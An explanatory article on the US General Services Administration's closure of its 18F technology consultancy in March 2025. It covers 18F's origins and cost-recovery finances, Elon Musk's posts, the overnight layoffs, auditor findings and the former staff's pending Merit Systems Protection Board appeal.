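# The closure of 18F, the US government's in-house technology consultancy, in March 2025

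## What 18F was and how it was closed

18F was a technology consultancy inside the US government. The General Services Administration (GSA) closed it in the early hours of Saturday 1 March 2025. All of its roughly 90 staff learned overnight that GSA was abolishing their jobs, and they lost access to their work computers the same night.

GSA handles buildings, purchasing and shared technology for the rest of the federal government. 18F belonged to its technology arm, Technology Transformation Services (TTS), which also runs Login.gov, a shared sign-in service for government websites, and Cloud.gov, a hosting platform. TTS is part of the Federal Acquisition Service, GSA's purchasing division. The US Digital Service, a White House team of technologists, started in the same year as 18F and had a similar mission. On 20 January 2025 President Trump renamed the Digital Service as the United States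 DOGE Service and made it the home of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting initiative associated with Elon Musk, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA announces new FAS, TTS leadership* (2025).

### A consultancy paid by its clients

18F grew out of the Presidential Innovation Fellows, a White House programme that began in 2012 and brought technologists into government for six to twelve months at a time. Early staff recount its origin in the TTS Handbook's *History and values of 18F*. Some of the fellows already wanted a permanent team, and the government shutdown and the failure of HealthCare.gov, the new federal health insurance website, in October 2013 encouraged them to pursue it. They found a budget, and extending their contracts was easy because they were already GSA employees. On 18 December, eight fellows became members of a GSA team that did not yet have a name.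 GSA officially launched the team on 19 March 2014 with 15 full-time staff and named it after the corner of 18th and F Streets in Washington, where the agency has its headquarters. The team grew tenfold in the following eighteen months and later shrank.

People often confused 18F with the US Digital Service, a White House team. *Learning From the Legacy of 18F* (Eaves and Hartley, 2025) compares the US Digital Service to the Marine Corps, because it sometimes joined failing projects uninvited, and 18F to the Peace Corps, because it went only where an agency had asked for it. Hartley co-founded 18F, so the account is friendly, but the contrast follows from how each team got its authority and money. 18F could not give agencies orders, and it was funded by fees.

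This arrangement is called cost recovery. GSA's Acquisition Services Fund paid for the staff up front, in effect as a loan, and 18F had to repay it with the fees it billed client agencies under signed agreements. By February 2025 the rate was $250 an hour, according to *Appeal of Terminations and Request for Processing as Class Appeal* (2025). Five former employees later brought that case before the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal civil servants' appeals against dismissals and layoffs, and it was still pending a year after the closure. In 18F's early years the fees did not cover its costs, and government auditors also faulted the team for ignoring federal and GSA rules, according to Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office* (2025). Eaves and Hartley argue that the constant need to sell its services sometimes kept 18F from working on the problems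 that mattered most.

Agencies paid 18F to help them build software or buy it. *Requiem for 18F*, by Moynihan, quotes at length Waldo Jaquith, who worked at 18F from 2016 to 2020 and describes both kinds of work. He and one colleague spent 18 months helping a court create its own open-source case management system. 18F also taught officials how to hire and oversee software vendors, and Jaquith led the writing of guidance on the subject that he says was downloaded more than 100,000 times in its first month. The two kinds of work overlapped, since many projects that produced a new website had an outside vendor doing part of the work, with 18F helping the agency choose and supervise it. In both cases, 18F aimed for its clients to stop needing its help.

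Cloud.gov, Login.gov and the US Web Design System, a kit of standard parts for federal websites, all started at 18F. They had since moved to other parts of TTS, so the closure of 18F in March 2025 did not end them.

GSA counted 455 projects by 18F's tenth anniversary in March 2024. The clients were 34 agencies, the Executive Office of the President, the House of Representatives and the Library of Congress. Reporters usually round the count to 450. They were still using that figure a year later, when 18F closed 18 days short of its eleventh anniversary, so it slightly undercounts the team's total work. GSA's examples include the Forest Service's online permits, the Justice Department's form for civil rights complaints and a redesign of weather.gov. The best-known project was Direct File, the Internal Revenue Service's free online tax-filing service, which 18F helped build with the US Digital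 Service.

### "That group has been deleted"

GSA got new leaders in the first week of the new administration. Stephen Ehikian, a software entrepreneur and most recently a vice president at Salesforce, took office as acting administrator on 20 January. He was to work closely with the DOGE team, according to GSA's *Stephen Ehikian appointed Acting Administrator and Deputy Administrator* (2025). On 24 January GSA (2025) announced that Thomas Shedd would direct TTS and also serve as deputy commissioner of the Federal Acquisition Service. Shedd, a mechanical engineer, had spent the previous eight years building factory software at Tesla, Musk's car company. Former 18F staff wrote in their appeal that Musk came to GSA headquarters on 30 January and met the new leadership.

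The next day, The Daily Wire, a conservative news site that had already run a series about TTS, published Luke Rosiak's article *‘Triggered’ No More*. 18F kept its code and much of its internal documentation public on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work, and Rosiak had gone through the log of recent changes. He found that staff had removed an "inclusion bot" that flagged words such as "guys" in colleagues' chat messages, a page on "psychological safety", and handbook passages about pronouns and about all-white or all-male panels. Rosiak called TTS and 18F "one of the most defiantly left-wing units in all of government" and presented the deletions as a surrender to "an Elon Musk lieutenant", meaning Shedd. He also named several employees, included pictures, and commented on their gender identity.

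Staff had a simpler reason to delete the pages, because the administration had told agencies to end diversity programmes and take down references to them. According to the appeal, Ehikian had already ordered TTS's Diversity Guild, a staff group, to shut on 26 January.

Rosiak promoted the article in a thread on X, the social network Musk owns. The former staff's appeal gives the order of Musk's posts in response. In the early hours of 1 February he reposted the article with the word "Deleted". He replied "The nightmare is over" to another post, then wrote again that 18F was "deleted". Later that day 18F's own X account disappeared. The appeal describes the account as suspended, while an Associated Press story carried by Newsday described it as deleted. On Monday 3 February Musk reposted a user who had called 18F a "far left government wide computer office" and linked it to "Elizabeth Warren's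 'Direct File' tax program". Musk added, "That group has been deleted."

The Guardian has called this last post Musk's first about 18F. It was the first to get wide attention, but the appellants describe earlier ones, and Nextgov/FCW's *Musk takes aim at GSA tech shop*, published the same Monday, also covers the one-word repost from the week before. The early "Deleted" could be read as a comment on the code, since the article was about deleted code, but the 3 February post can't be read that way.

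Musk's claim was also untrue when he wrote it. A TTS employee told Nextgov/FCW that staff could still do their work, and 18F's website was up that evening. GSA did not answer when reporters asked whether the team still existed. Two days later, CNN (2025) could not establish whether it had been dissolved.

Most of the public worry was about Direct File, because the tax season had opened on 27 January and the service now covered 25 states, up from 12 the year before. The service belonged to the IRS, so closing 18F did not mean closing Direct File, although Musk's post could be read that way. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had promised at his confirmation hearing to keep it running for the season, and a person with knowledge of the IRS workforce told the Associated Press that it was still accepting returns.

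18F continued its ordinary work for nearly four weeks after Musk's post. On the day of the post, Shedd met TTS staff and called them the "gold standard" of civic technologists, according to a letter the staff published after the closure, which Civic Tech Field Guide's *Alt 18F* reproduces. The week before, he had written to them that the administration had a list of urgent digital projects and saw TTS as a key source of talent. But on 31 January, managers at the Federal Acquisition Service had told a staff meeting that GSA's leadership planned to cut the agency's spending by half. Through February, the staff argued with Shedd over DOGE's interviews with employees and its demands for access to systems.

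The formal process began on 11 February, when Trump ordered agencies to begin large-scale reductions in force. A reduction in force (RIF) is the federal layoff procedure, and rules govern which employees keep a job. Legally, a RIF abolishes a position without making a finding against the person who holds it, and much of the later appeal depends on this distinction. Ehikian told GSA staff on 24 February that the agency would conduct a RIF. Around the same time, managers moved sixteen people out of 18F to other jobs in GSA, according to the appeal. On 28 February, twelve senior executives left the Federal Acquisition Service.

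### The night of 28 February

18F staff say they received their layoff notices at midnight Eastern time. An email from Shedd followed at 1:01 a.m., according to Bloomberg, which obtained the email and whose story Accounting Today reprinted as *Trump shutters Obama-era tech office*. Staff seem to have lost their government email at once, and they began phoning each other in the middle of the night, according to FedScoop's *GSA shutters 18F, possibly leaving agencies in the lurch*. Their devices also stopped working. The staff complained in their letter that they could not hand over any of their projects, and that GSA wanted its equipment back but they could not look up how or where to return it without their email.

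GSA put everyone on administrative leave, so they stayed on the payroll but could not work. The notices set their separation from federal service for the end of April, sixty days later. The team stopped work on 1 March, but headlines saying they were fired that day were about two months early.

Sources also disagree about the day. GSA told The Stack, an IT news site, that it had notified the staff on Friday 28 February, and the appellants also use that date. Most press reports and the website that former 18F staff now run give Saturday 1 March. The notices arrived at midnight, so they can be dated to either day. GSA and the appellants probably follow the notices, while the reporters took their date from Shedd's email.

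Shedd wrote that GSA had identified 18F as "non-critical", and he cited executive orders and a GSA memo on cutting "non-essential consulting". He said the decision came with "explicit direction from the top levels of leadership" in both GSA and the administration, and that no other TTS programme was affected for now. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA eliminates 18F* and reports from several other outlets quote the same sentences from copies of the email, so its wording is not in doubt.

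The posts, emails and press reports establish the order of events quite firmly, but not who chose 18F for closure or why. Shedd signed the email and indicated that the decision came from above him, without naming anyone. Musk is an obvious candidate because he had announced the result 26 days in advance, but his post does not prove that he ordered the closure, and GSA was by then cutting staff well beyond 18F. The decision may have been made later in February, after Shedd's praise on the 3rd, or it may already have been made and Shedd either did not know or did not say.

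GSA never gave reporters a number of people affected, which is why the figures vary. A GSA employee told Federal News Network that about 85 people were affected, and Bloomberg also reported about 85 notices. A GSA source gave Reuters a figure of roughly 90, in a story Free Malaysia Today published as *Musk’s DOGE fires federal tech team that built free tax-filing site* (2025), and two of the affected employees gave Nextgov/FCW about the same figure. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s DOGE shuts down the GSA’s technology unit* (2025) has the highest count, 90 to 100. The appeal lists five named appellants and "about eighty" others, though it also puts the whole office at about ninety.

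These figures can mostly be reconciled. Five plus eighty is 85, which matches the lower press figure, and the class covers only people with more than a year of continuous service. Adding the sixteen people transferred in late February brings the total to about 100, so the higher figures may describe the team a few weeks earlier. This calculation does not appear in any source, and all the numbers are round. The safest estimate is that about 85 to 90 people received notices.

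On 2 March Musk posted "Deleted" again, in reply to his own repost of the Daily Wire article, according to the appeal. By then 18F's official website had gone offline, along with its guides for other agencies. The Intercept's *Musk Is Firing Federal Workers Who Prevent Bloated Tech Contracts* (2025) noted in an update that one of the guides, on how to avoid being misled by software vendors, was back by 21 March, but much of the site was still down.

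## The government's reasons and the financial record

GSA's reasons for closing 18F came out in stages. On the night of the closure, Shedd called the team "non-critical" and cited a memo on consulting and the president's 11 February order on large-scale layoffs. The parts of his email that Nextgov/FCW and Federal News Network quoted do not mention money. A GSA spokesperson cited the same order when MeriTalk, a federal technology news site, asked about the closure.

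According to the former 18F staff's appeal, the layoff notices gave no reason except that the positions were being abolished. The notices cited three presidential directives: the hiring freeze of 20 January, an order of 10 February closing the Federal Executive Institute (a training school for senior officials), and the order of 11 February. Only the last dealt with layoffs, and it did not mention 18F.

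At a town hall for TTS staff on 6 March, five days after the closure, Shedd said that 18F had fallen about $18 million short of its costs in fiscal 2024 and lost another $5 million in fiscal 2025, and that its rates were at the top of the market. GSA later told the Guardian that no statute required 18F and that its work was not critical.

The February order explains why GSA was laying people off, but not why it picked 18F. That depends on the other reasons.

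### Consulting and statute

The "recent memo" in Shedd's email was probably Ehikian's letter of 6 February to agency heads, *Assistance with Terminating, Descoping, and Justifying Consulting Contracts* (Ehikian, 2025). Ehikian defined "any contract that merely generates a report, research, coaching, or an artifact" as non-essential. He asked agencies to end such contracts, shrink them or justify each one in a sentence, and said GSA had already ended $80 million worth of its own. The other candidate is a 26 February memo, reported by FedScoop, about ten large consulting firms. It let an agency keep a contract if a senior official certified that the work was mission-critical and provided "substantive technical support".

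Read literally, neither memo applied to 18F, because both were about contracts with companies and 18F was a government office that worked for other government offices. Ehikian ended the first memo by offering to help agencies depend less on "outside consultants". Shedd's email referred to non-essential consulting "functions", which extended the policy from contracts to civil servants. GSA was free to apply the same reasoning to its own staff, but that reasoning covered 18F only if its work met the definition.

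18F ran workshops, did user research, coached officials and published guides, and much of this work led to working software. 18F's *Contracting and acquisition*, on the website former staff now run, describes a three-day workshop with a court that had been stuck with the same software licence since the 1980s. The workshop produced a solicitation, the document that invites vendors to bid. New code was being written 70 days after the court posted the solicitation, and the court eventually moved nearly a million cases into the new system.

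18F also helped build software directly. GSA's *TTS made a lasting impact with civic tech in FY24* (2024) credits 18F with helping six agencies launch software products in one year, including the Direct File pilot. Federal News Network wrote at the time of the closure that 18F clearly did more than GSA's definition covers, and that seems right.

Shedd's list of programmes that would continue included another GSA consultancy, the Centers of Excellence. This TTS programme advises agencies on subjects such as cloud computing and artificial intelligence, and charges fees as 18F did. GSA had put the two under one office at the start of fiscal 2024 to share business development and financial management, according to its *Acquisition Services Fund Fiscal Year 2025 Congressional Justification*. One difference is that Congress had written the Centers into law in 2020, while 18F existed only because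 GSA's administrators chose to run it.

The statutory reason is accurate, and it fits Shedd's choices better than the consulting memo does. It made 18F easy to close but did not require GSA to do so. Shedd told staff that TTS would keep work that met the administration's definition of "critical", but his reported remarks do not include that definition, so it is harder to test whether 18F's work met it.

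### The shortfall and the hourly rate

Federal law requires GSA to set the Acquisition Services Fund's prices so that they recover its costs. For 18F, these included direct costs, mainly salaries, and indirect costs, such as a share of GSA's overhead. Managers tracked progress with a utilization rate, the number of hours billed to clients divided by the number available. *Organizational financial management*, an 18F handbook page archived in January 2025, describes overhead from TTS and GSA as a large expense that the consulting office could not control. It also states that the office aimed to cover its direct costs. Because the fund had to recover indirect costs as well, the team could have met its own target and still shown a loss in GSA's accounts.

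A worked illustration gives a sense of scale. It assumes 90 staff, 2,080 paid hours each per year, 70% of those hours billed to clients, and the February 2025 rate of $250:

- 90 × 2,080 × 0.70 = 131,040 billable hours
- 131,040 × $250 = about $32.8 million in fees
- $18 million ÷ 131,040 = about $137 an hour to close the gap

On these numbers, 18F would have had to charge about $387 an hour to break even, and its fees covered roughly 65% of its costs. The result depends heavily on the 70% figure for the share of hours billed. GSA's inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, found that staff billed only 48% of the hours they logged between October 2014 and July 2016 (evaluation reproduced in Horne, 2017). At 48%, the same 90 people would bring in about $22.5 million and need another $200 an hour.

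The illustration is not a substitute for 18F's accounts, which GSA has not published. GSA's budget justification discusses the revenue of TTS as a whole, and Shedd's reported remarks include the losses but not the revenue, headcount or costs behind them. The $250 rate also may not have applied in fiscal 2024.

The illustration also implies a cost of about $564,000 per employee, which looks too high for salaries alone. 18F's staff were all in the top two grades of the ordinary federal pay scale, where salaries were capped at about $192,000 in 2024. Either the team billed much less than assumed in the illustration, or it carried a lot of overhead. The difference affects how much the closure saved, because abolishing jobs ends GSA's salary payments but not its general overhead. GSA must charge 18F's share of that overhead to other programmes.

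The $5 million loss for fiscal 2025 might indicate improvement. The fiscal year began in October, so if the figure covers the five months to the closure, 18F was on course to lose about $12 million, a third less than in fiscal 2024.

According to FedScoop's *GSA to reduce tech services arm by 50%, eliminate non-statutory work*, Shedd said that 18F's recent rates were "on the very high end" of the technology consulting market. He added that a planned increase would have made its staff some of the most expensive technology consultants in the country, costing agencies far more than outside firms. Three orders in HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, allow a rough comparison.

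| Work | Bidders | Hours billed | Average hourly rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18F, February 2025 | none | not public | $250 | 18F |
| Contractor order, 2024 | 1 | 47,439 | $262 | HigherGov |
| Contractor order, 2024 | 17 | 4,964 | $173 | HigherGov |
| Contractor order, 2025 | 13 | 5,831 | $133 | HigherGov |

Three orders are too few to establish a market average, and the contractors' figures may mix junior and senior staff. Still, $250 is near the top of this small range, and $387 would be well above it. Shedd's comparison is plausible, particularly for the higher price, although he did not say what that price would have been.

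GSA also complained that private consultants charged too much. After the closure, Josh Gruenbaum, the commissioner of the Federal Acquisition Service, told consulting firms that their offers of savings were "wholly insufficient, to the point of being insulting", FedScoop reported. In a June letter, GSA (2025) told firms to justify their prices without "consultant gobbledygook". Outside firms could be overpriced and still cost less than 18F, but GSA has not published a comparison.

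Shedd kept the Integrated Award Environment, which runs the government's contracting databases, even though it had an annual shortfall of about $75 million according to GSA's budget justification. Statutes and regulations require those databases, so the legal basis again seems to have mattered more than the finances.

### What the auditors found

18F's losses began in its first year. In October 2016, GSA's inspector general reported a cumulative loss of more than $31 million (GSA OIG, 2016). The table shows the yearly figures from that evaluation alongside those Shedd gave in 2025.

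| Fiscal year | Revenue | Spending | Shortfall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0 | $8.6 million | $8.6 million | Horne |
| 2015 | $22.3 million | $31.8 million | $9.5 million | Horne |
| 2016, first nine months | $27.8 million | $41.3 million | $13.5 million | Horne |
| 2024 | not public | not public | about $18 million | FedScoop |
| 2025, part of the year | not public | not public | $5 million | FedScoop |

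The inspector general blamed optimistic forecasts, fast hiring and too much unbilled time. 18F's managers had projected $84 million in revenue for fiscal 2016, and the staff had grown from 33 to 201 in two years. Unbilled work included about 14,000 hours of publicity, worth an estimated $2.3 million, and 727 hours on branding. The auditors also counted about 20 hours spent on two bots, one that paired colleagues for coffee and the "inclusion bot" that The Daily Wire covered eight years later.

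18F's director of operations wrote in February 2016 that "there are some of us that don't give rip about the losses". GSA's administrator at the time, Denise Turner Roth, and her deputy defended the spending as an investment. They told the auditors that many programmes in the same fund lost money at first, and that some were not expected to break even within five years.

18F also began some work before its agreements were signed. Of 202 agreements with clients, 101 covered periods that began before both sides had signed, and staff had already logged billable hours on 50 of those. That put at least $1.3 million in fees at risk, and perhaps as much as $4.4 million. GSA's lawyers had warned 18F at least 22 times not to do this. The employee in charge of agreements replied that signatures took 35 to 65 days and that clients often needed help at once. The auditors also checked the bills for ten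 agreements and found six apparent errors, including overcharges of about $126,000. They had picked those ten because they looked risky, so the error rate is a poor guide to 18F's billing in general.

A whistleblower then alleged to the Office of Special Counsel, which handles such disclosures by federal employees, that GSA had been illegally financing TTS from the Acquisition Services Fund. In April 2017 Timothy Horne, GSA's acting administrator, replied with a report that found the funding arrangement lawful. But it concluded that TTS had broken the Economy Act, the law on work that one agency does for another, by failing to recover its full costs, and that TTS's leaders had committed gross mismanagement. It found no gross waste of funds or abuse of authority.

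GSA's own lawyers wrote that report, and the whistleblower had challenged their advice, so its finding that the arrangement was lawful was not independent. The lawyers suggested either moving the fee-funded parts of TTS back into the Federal Acquisition Service or paying for TTS from a fund that does not require full repayment. The criticism of TTS rests on the inspector general's work, including a second evaluation, from February 2017, which found that 18F had routinely bypassed GSA's IT security rules.

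GSA accepted the inspector general's recommendations and promised full cost recovery by fiscal 2019. Under GSA's *18F Corrective Action Plan*, the first new procedures, on internal projects and timekeeping, were ready in February 2017. The finances seem to have improved for a while. Ashley Owens, 18F's acting director, told staff in October 2021 that the team had cut unbilled roles starting in 2018 and had kept missing its target "by very small amounts", according to Nextgov's *GSA’s Tech Shops Face $30M Deficit After Priority Change Last Year* (2022).

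By then TTS's leaders had stopped trying to break even. In September 2021 the director, David Zvenyach, told employees to concentrate on delivery and not to "suffer under the weight of cost recovery". TTS could better afford losses because Congress had put $150 million of pandemic recovery money into another fund that supports it. By the end of July 2022 TTS as a whole had spent $65.9 million that fiscal year and taken in $35.5 million. Nextgov does not give 18F's share of the gap. By January 2025 cost recovery was again the main measure of financial health in the handbook, so the fiscal 2024 loss may partly result from the years when managers had told staff not to worry about it.

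### Who misled agencies about Login.gov

The most serious later finding concerned Login.gov. GSA OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* for the six months to March 2023 reports that GSA had knowingly billed 22 agencies more than $10 million for identity checks that did not meet the government standard it claimed they met. GSA had also made misleading statements to get $187 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for federal IT upgrades.

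Federal News Network wrote that 18F had lied to the agencies, but the inspector general's summary attributes the conduct to GSA and does not mention 18F. Login.gov had moved from 18F to TTS's Office of Solutions by 2022, according to Nextgov, and the Guardian's sources also described it as a separate unit. Federal News Network probably confused 18F with TTS. The inspector general's finding is therefore weak evidence against 18F, and Shedd kept Login.gov when GSA closed 18F.

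### Savings outside GSA's accounts

The former staff argue in their appeal that 18F's work "mostly paid for itself". That is compatible with an $18 million loss if "mostly" means about 65%, as in the illustration, though that is still less than the fund required. They also say that demand far exceeded capacity, with tens of millions of dollars in agreed work waiting for staff. If so, 18F could probably have raised its prices without running out of clients, which weakens Shedd's argument that a price increase would have made it uncompetitive. But the handbook warns that higher prices could reduce demand, and a queue at $250 an hour doesn't prove there would have been one at $387.

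Closing the team also cost money, because the staff stayed on the payroll for two months without billing anyone. Under the illustration's assumptions, GSA gave up about $5.5 million in fees during that time, slightly more than the loss Shedd reported for fiscal 2025. This was a one-time cost, so it would not outweigh a lasting saving.

The larger claim is that 18F saved other agencies money by keeping them out of bad contracts. A former Canadian public servant, drawing on Waldo Jaquith, explains how this could work in *18F's profound legacy of procurement reform* (sboots.ca, 2025). Officials often don't know what custom software should cost, so they budget whatever vendors propose. Jaquith suggests measuring bids in "scrum team years". One software team of four to ten people costs about $1 million to $2 million a year, so a $20 million bid should buy between 10 and 20 years of a team's work.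 An agency about to pay $50 million for ten team years would be overpaying by at least $30 million.

Catching one such contract would save more than 18F's shortfall for fiscal 2024. But the saving would go to the client agency, and GSA's accounts would show only the hours 18F billed for the advice. Cheaper outside consultants might not be a good substitute, since a firm that sells software to the government has a reason not to tell an agency that it is overpaying.

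The argument is sound but incomplete, because nobody appears to have added up the savings. The sboots.ca post describes the reports of hundreds of millions of dollars in savings as anecdotes. In 2016 TTS's acting commissioner told the inspector general that 18F had saved "millions" on a child welfare system in California, but showed no calculation. A proper estimate would have to establish what each agency would have bought without 18F's advice, and whether the cheaper project worked. GSA published estimates of this kind for the Centers of Excellence in a budget document, which credited their work at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention with freeing about $200 million of staff time a year. The document's entry for 18F lists projects and guides but gives no figure for savings.

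## Staff accounts, the legal appeal and the civic-tech response

The former staff disputed GSA's reasons from the first day. In an open letter dated 1 March 2025, which Civic Tech Field Guide reproduces, they wrote that 18F had been doing "exactly the type of work that DOGE claims to want". Their best evidence was Shedd's "gold standard" remark of 3 February. He had also told the staff that they had been doing this work long before he knew their group existed. But he was a new director speaking to all of TTS, so his praise is weak evidence of what he thought of 18F in particular.

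The letter's other main complaint was the lack of a handover. On Friday 28 February the staff were still working with agencies on weather data, passports and tax filing. GSA kept paying them until the end of April, so it could have used those two months for a handover. Its public statements don't explain why it didn't.

The staff also wrote that the closure surprised them and their clients. The timing clearly surprised them, but they must have known closure was possible, since Musk had called 18F "deleted" four weeks earlier and Ehikian had already announced layoffs.

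### Theories about the motive

Three unnamed former employees told The Intercept that 18F's scrutiny of technology spending had made it a target. One described the closure as "a move to cut the brakes guarding against reckless government technology spending" and said Musk and other private interests could now get in with less scrutiny. Another said 18F would have objected openly to contracts that enriched Musk or Trump's allies. The former staff also pointed to the $38 billion Musk had already collected in federal contracts.

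This theory rests on what 18F might have done. None of the three described a Musk company contract that 18F had questioned. 18F advised only the agencies that hired it, so an agency that wanted to sign a bad contract could do so without consulting it. Eaves and Hartley write that traditional contractors lobbied against 18F, which makes industry hostility plausible, but they name no contractor and do not connect the lobbying with the closure. GSA was also pressing the big consulting firms to cut their prices that spring, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to protect vendors.

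GSA told The Intercept that 18F had missed its cost recovery plan every year since 2014. One former employee replied that the target had never been achievable because GSA had set it to fund work across the wider agency, not to match 18F's own costs.

Waldo Jaquith offered a different explanation, telling Don Moynihan, who studies public administration, that 18F was "too effective" for Republicans who wanted to show that government does not work. Lindsay Young, 18F's executive director and longest-serving employee, took a similar view in a post that Moynihan quotes: "People who own skyscrapers are afraid of 100 people who made websites better." Moynihan suggests that attacks by right-wing media may also have contributed. They had portrayed 18F as a group of radicals, mostly because it was an inclusive workplace, especially for LGBTQ employees.

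Moynihan's explanation is the only one of these that Musk's posts directly support. It is also the closest to the case that the former staff took to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB). They did not mention the vendor theory in their appeal.

### How GSA carried out the layoff

Young and four colleagues, Miatta Myers, Christian Crumlish, James Tranovich and Kate Fisher, filed the appeal on 28 May 2025 on behalf of about 80 people. They are seeking reinstatement, back pay, benefits and legal fees. Part of their case is procedural and could succeed even if nobody had a political motive.

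In an ordinary RIF, the agency first defines a "competitive area", the part of the organisation within which employees compete to keep their jobs. It then ranks them on a retention register by type of appointment, veteran status, length of service and performance. An employee whose job is cut can sometimes take the job of a lower-ranked colleague, which the rules call "bumping" or "retreating".

GSA drew the competitive area around 18F alone, so its staff could compete only with each other to keep their jobs. The 18F appellants say that GSA compiled no proper registers ranking employees, held no competition and let nobody displace a lower-ranked employee ("bump or retreat"). They asked for the paperwork in at least three emails between 2 and 7 March. An unsigned reply on 23 April, a week before their jobs ended, stated that GSA had used "liquidation provisions", which take no account of how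 employees rank.

Under the layoff rules, liquidation means abolishing every position in a competitive area. Given the reply, most of the procedural complaints therefore depend on whether GSA was allowed to draw the area so narrowly. If it was, ranking employees would have made little difference, because nobody was staying. If the area should have covered all of TTS, some 18F staff might have kept a job by moving to another team. The appellants call the boundary improper but cite no earlier case on how wide it had to be.

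Managers moved sixteen people out of 18F in late February, and those sixteen were not laid off with the rest. According to the appellants, eleven of them were white men, and staff had objected to the transfers as discriminatory. The appeal does not give the make-up of the whole team, so these numbers cannot show whether white men were over-represented.

The appellants also argue that GSA did not make the decision itself. Under federal regulations, each agency determines which positions it needs, and Shedd's email had cited "explicit direction" from leaders in both GSA and the administration. But GSA later told The Intercept that its own leaders had decided after "a thorough review" and "with concurrence from the Administration". The difference matters legally because an agency may consider the president's wishes but, the appellants argue, may not let outsiders decide for it.

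The appellants name Musk, DOGE, the White House budget office and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, as outsiders. In May 2025 a federal court in California ruled that no statute let DOGE, the budget office or OPM order mass layoffs at other agencies. The Supreme Court paused the court's injunction in July, so the ruling now helps the appellants less than it did when they filed.

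The appellants' most useful factual claim may be that, within about thirty days of the notices, the Federal Acquisition Service advertised positions "much like those held by some 18F staff". In a 1984 case they cite, the MSPB rejected an agency's claim that it was short of work, because the agency had been creating jobs in the same division during the layoff. But the appeal doesn't list the advertised positions, so outsiders can't judge how similar they were.

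### The claim of retaliation

In the rest of the appeal, the appellants allege that the administration closed 18F to punish its staff for their perceived politics, for what they said about diversity, and for objecting to how Shedd and DOGE sought access to government systems.

The diversity dispute began with the Diversity Guild, which 18F employees had started in 2015 to make the team more welcoming and widen its pool of applicants. TTS later took over the guilds and paid for half of the Diversity Guild leaders' working time. When Ehikian ordered the guild and its chat channel closed in January 2025, 18F staff told Shedd and his deputy that this restricted their speech. They also opposed the removal of pronouns from chat profiles on 31 January.

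Shedd had ordered some staff to attend one-to-one meetings with people who were said to work for DOGE. Most of the interviewers would not give their full names, according to the appeal, and some invitations came from private email addresses. Staff asked whether the interviewers were government employees.

On 10 February Shedd asked for full access to TTS's systems, including some that 18F ran. 18F staff replied that a director does not normally need administrator access, that neither he nor the DOGE personnel had completed the required vetting, and that nobody had given a business reason. They cited the federal information security law and raised privacy concerns about data in Login.gov and Notify, another TTS service. The officer responsible for system security nevertheless told staff to grant access. In the open letter, the staff said that some people had resigned rather than comply and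 others had lost access to work chat after objecting.

The argument continued on 21 February, when someone posted a long message telling Shedd that Musk's posts had damaged TTS more than any staff complaint had, and suggesting he give his superiors "a little upward feedback". By then people on X had circulated the names of 18F employees, and some of those employees had paid to have their details removed from websites. The appellants say Shedd did not answer their question about this, and that GSA's security office did not contact them after they reported threats.

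These events show open conflict between the staff and their new managers, but they don't show that the conflict caused the closure. The guild belonged to all of TTS, although 18F supplied more of its leaders than any other part did. The access dispute also covered Login.gov, which GSA kept. The appellants therefore need to explain why only 18F closed. Musk's posts support their case, because he named 18F and endorsed attacks on its politics weeks before GSA gave a financial reason. But the appeal's claim of a conspiracy between Musk, Shedd and others rests mostly on the sequence of events, and it identifies no document or witness linking the posts to the decision by GSA's leaders.

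The appellants concede that not everyone at 18F objected to the access requests. They argue that the law also covers those who did not, because managers saw the whole team as whistleblowers. They cite MSPB cases from the 1990s that protected people associated with a whistleblower.

### What each side has to prove

The most important precedent is the Merit Systems Protection Board's 1980 decision in *Losure v. Interstate Commerce Commission*. Jean Losure worked in the commission's congressional relations office. After the commission removed her two superiors for alleged misconduct, it moved her to another location and gave her mostly clerical work. It then created a more senior post with almost the same duties as hers, although its own reviewers had advised that the workload didn't justify one. Losure applied for the post but did not get it, and the commission then abolished her job.

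The official who first heard her appeal ruled against her because nobody at the agency had openly expressed dissatisfaction with her. The Merit Systems Protection Board reversed that decision, holding that an agency may not use a RIF as "a pretext for summary removal" and that wanting to get rid of people associated with a discredited office is not a valid reason for one. An agency can break this rule without acting in bad faith. The rule matters because an agency that removes people for personal reasons must bring charges against them and let them respond, which a RIF does not require.

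*Losure* also settled who has to prove what:

1. The agency must give evidence of a permitted reason, such as lack of work, shortage of funds or reorganisation.
2. The employee can then offer evidence that casts doubt on that reason. If the employee offers none, the agency's evidence is normally enough.
3. The agency must still persuade the board that its reason was more likely than not the real one. The employee does not have to prove an improper motive.

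GSA should be able to manage the first step. In a later case, the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Sahni Opinion and Order* accepted a shortage of funds as legitimate on its face, and GSA can cite the $18 million shortfall. It could also argue reorganisation. A GSA spokesperson told FedScoop on the day of the closure that the layoffs were part of a "Reduction in Force (RIF) and reorganization plan", although the appellants say that their notices mentioned no reorganisation. GSA was also shrinking through resignations. Nextgov's *Fired GSA 18F employees appeal to have jobs reinstated* (2025) reports, citing two GSA staff, that more than 2,100 employees had accepted an offer to resign by the time of the appeal.

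The appellants would probably cite Musk's posts, the bare notices, Shedd's praise and the new vacancies in response. That evidence seems enough to cast some doubt on GSA's reason, but their case is harder than Losure's in one respect, because her duties continued under another job title, while GSA did close 18F. The outcome may depend largely on whether the advertised jobs were the old ones in a different part of the agency.

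The whistleblower claim requires the employees to show that their disclosures contributed to the decision. GSA must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision without the disclosures, a higher standard than it faces under *Losure*.

The appellants could also win without any finding about politics. Losure had alleged political partisanship as well, but the board did not rule on that claim because it had already decided to cancel her removal. If the 18F staff win on the competitive area or the missing reason, Musk's role could remain unclear.

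GSA told FedScoop that it had sent the notices "in accordance with OPM and GSA policies and guidelines", and repeated this to The Intercept. It does not appear to have published a formal answer to the appeal, and the White House did not respond to a request for comment, according to the Associated Press' *Fired federal tech staffers file retaliation claim* (2025).

### Where the case stands

The appeal was still pending on 1 March 2026, when the former staff, writing as 18F (2026), published a statement on the first anniversary of the closure. By June, they had posted nothing newer on their 18F updates page. Under MSPB regulations, a judge should decide within 30 days of filing whether a case can proceed as a class appeal, but the group has not announced that decision.

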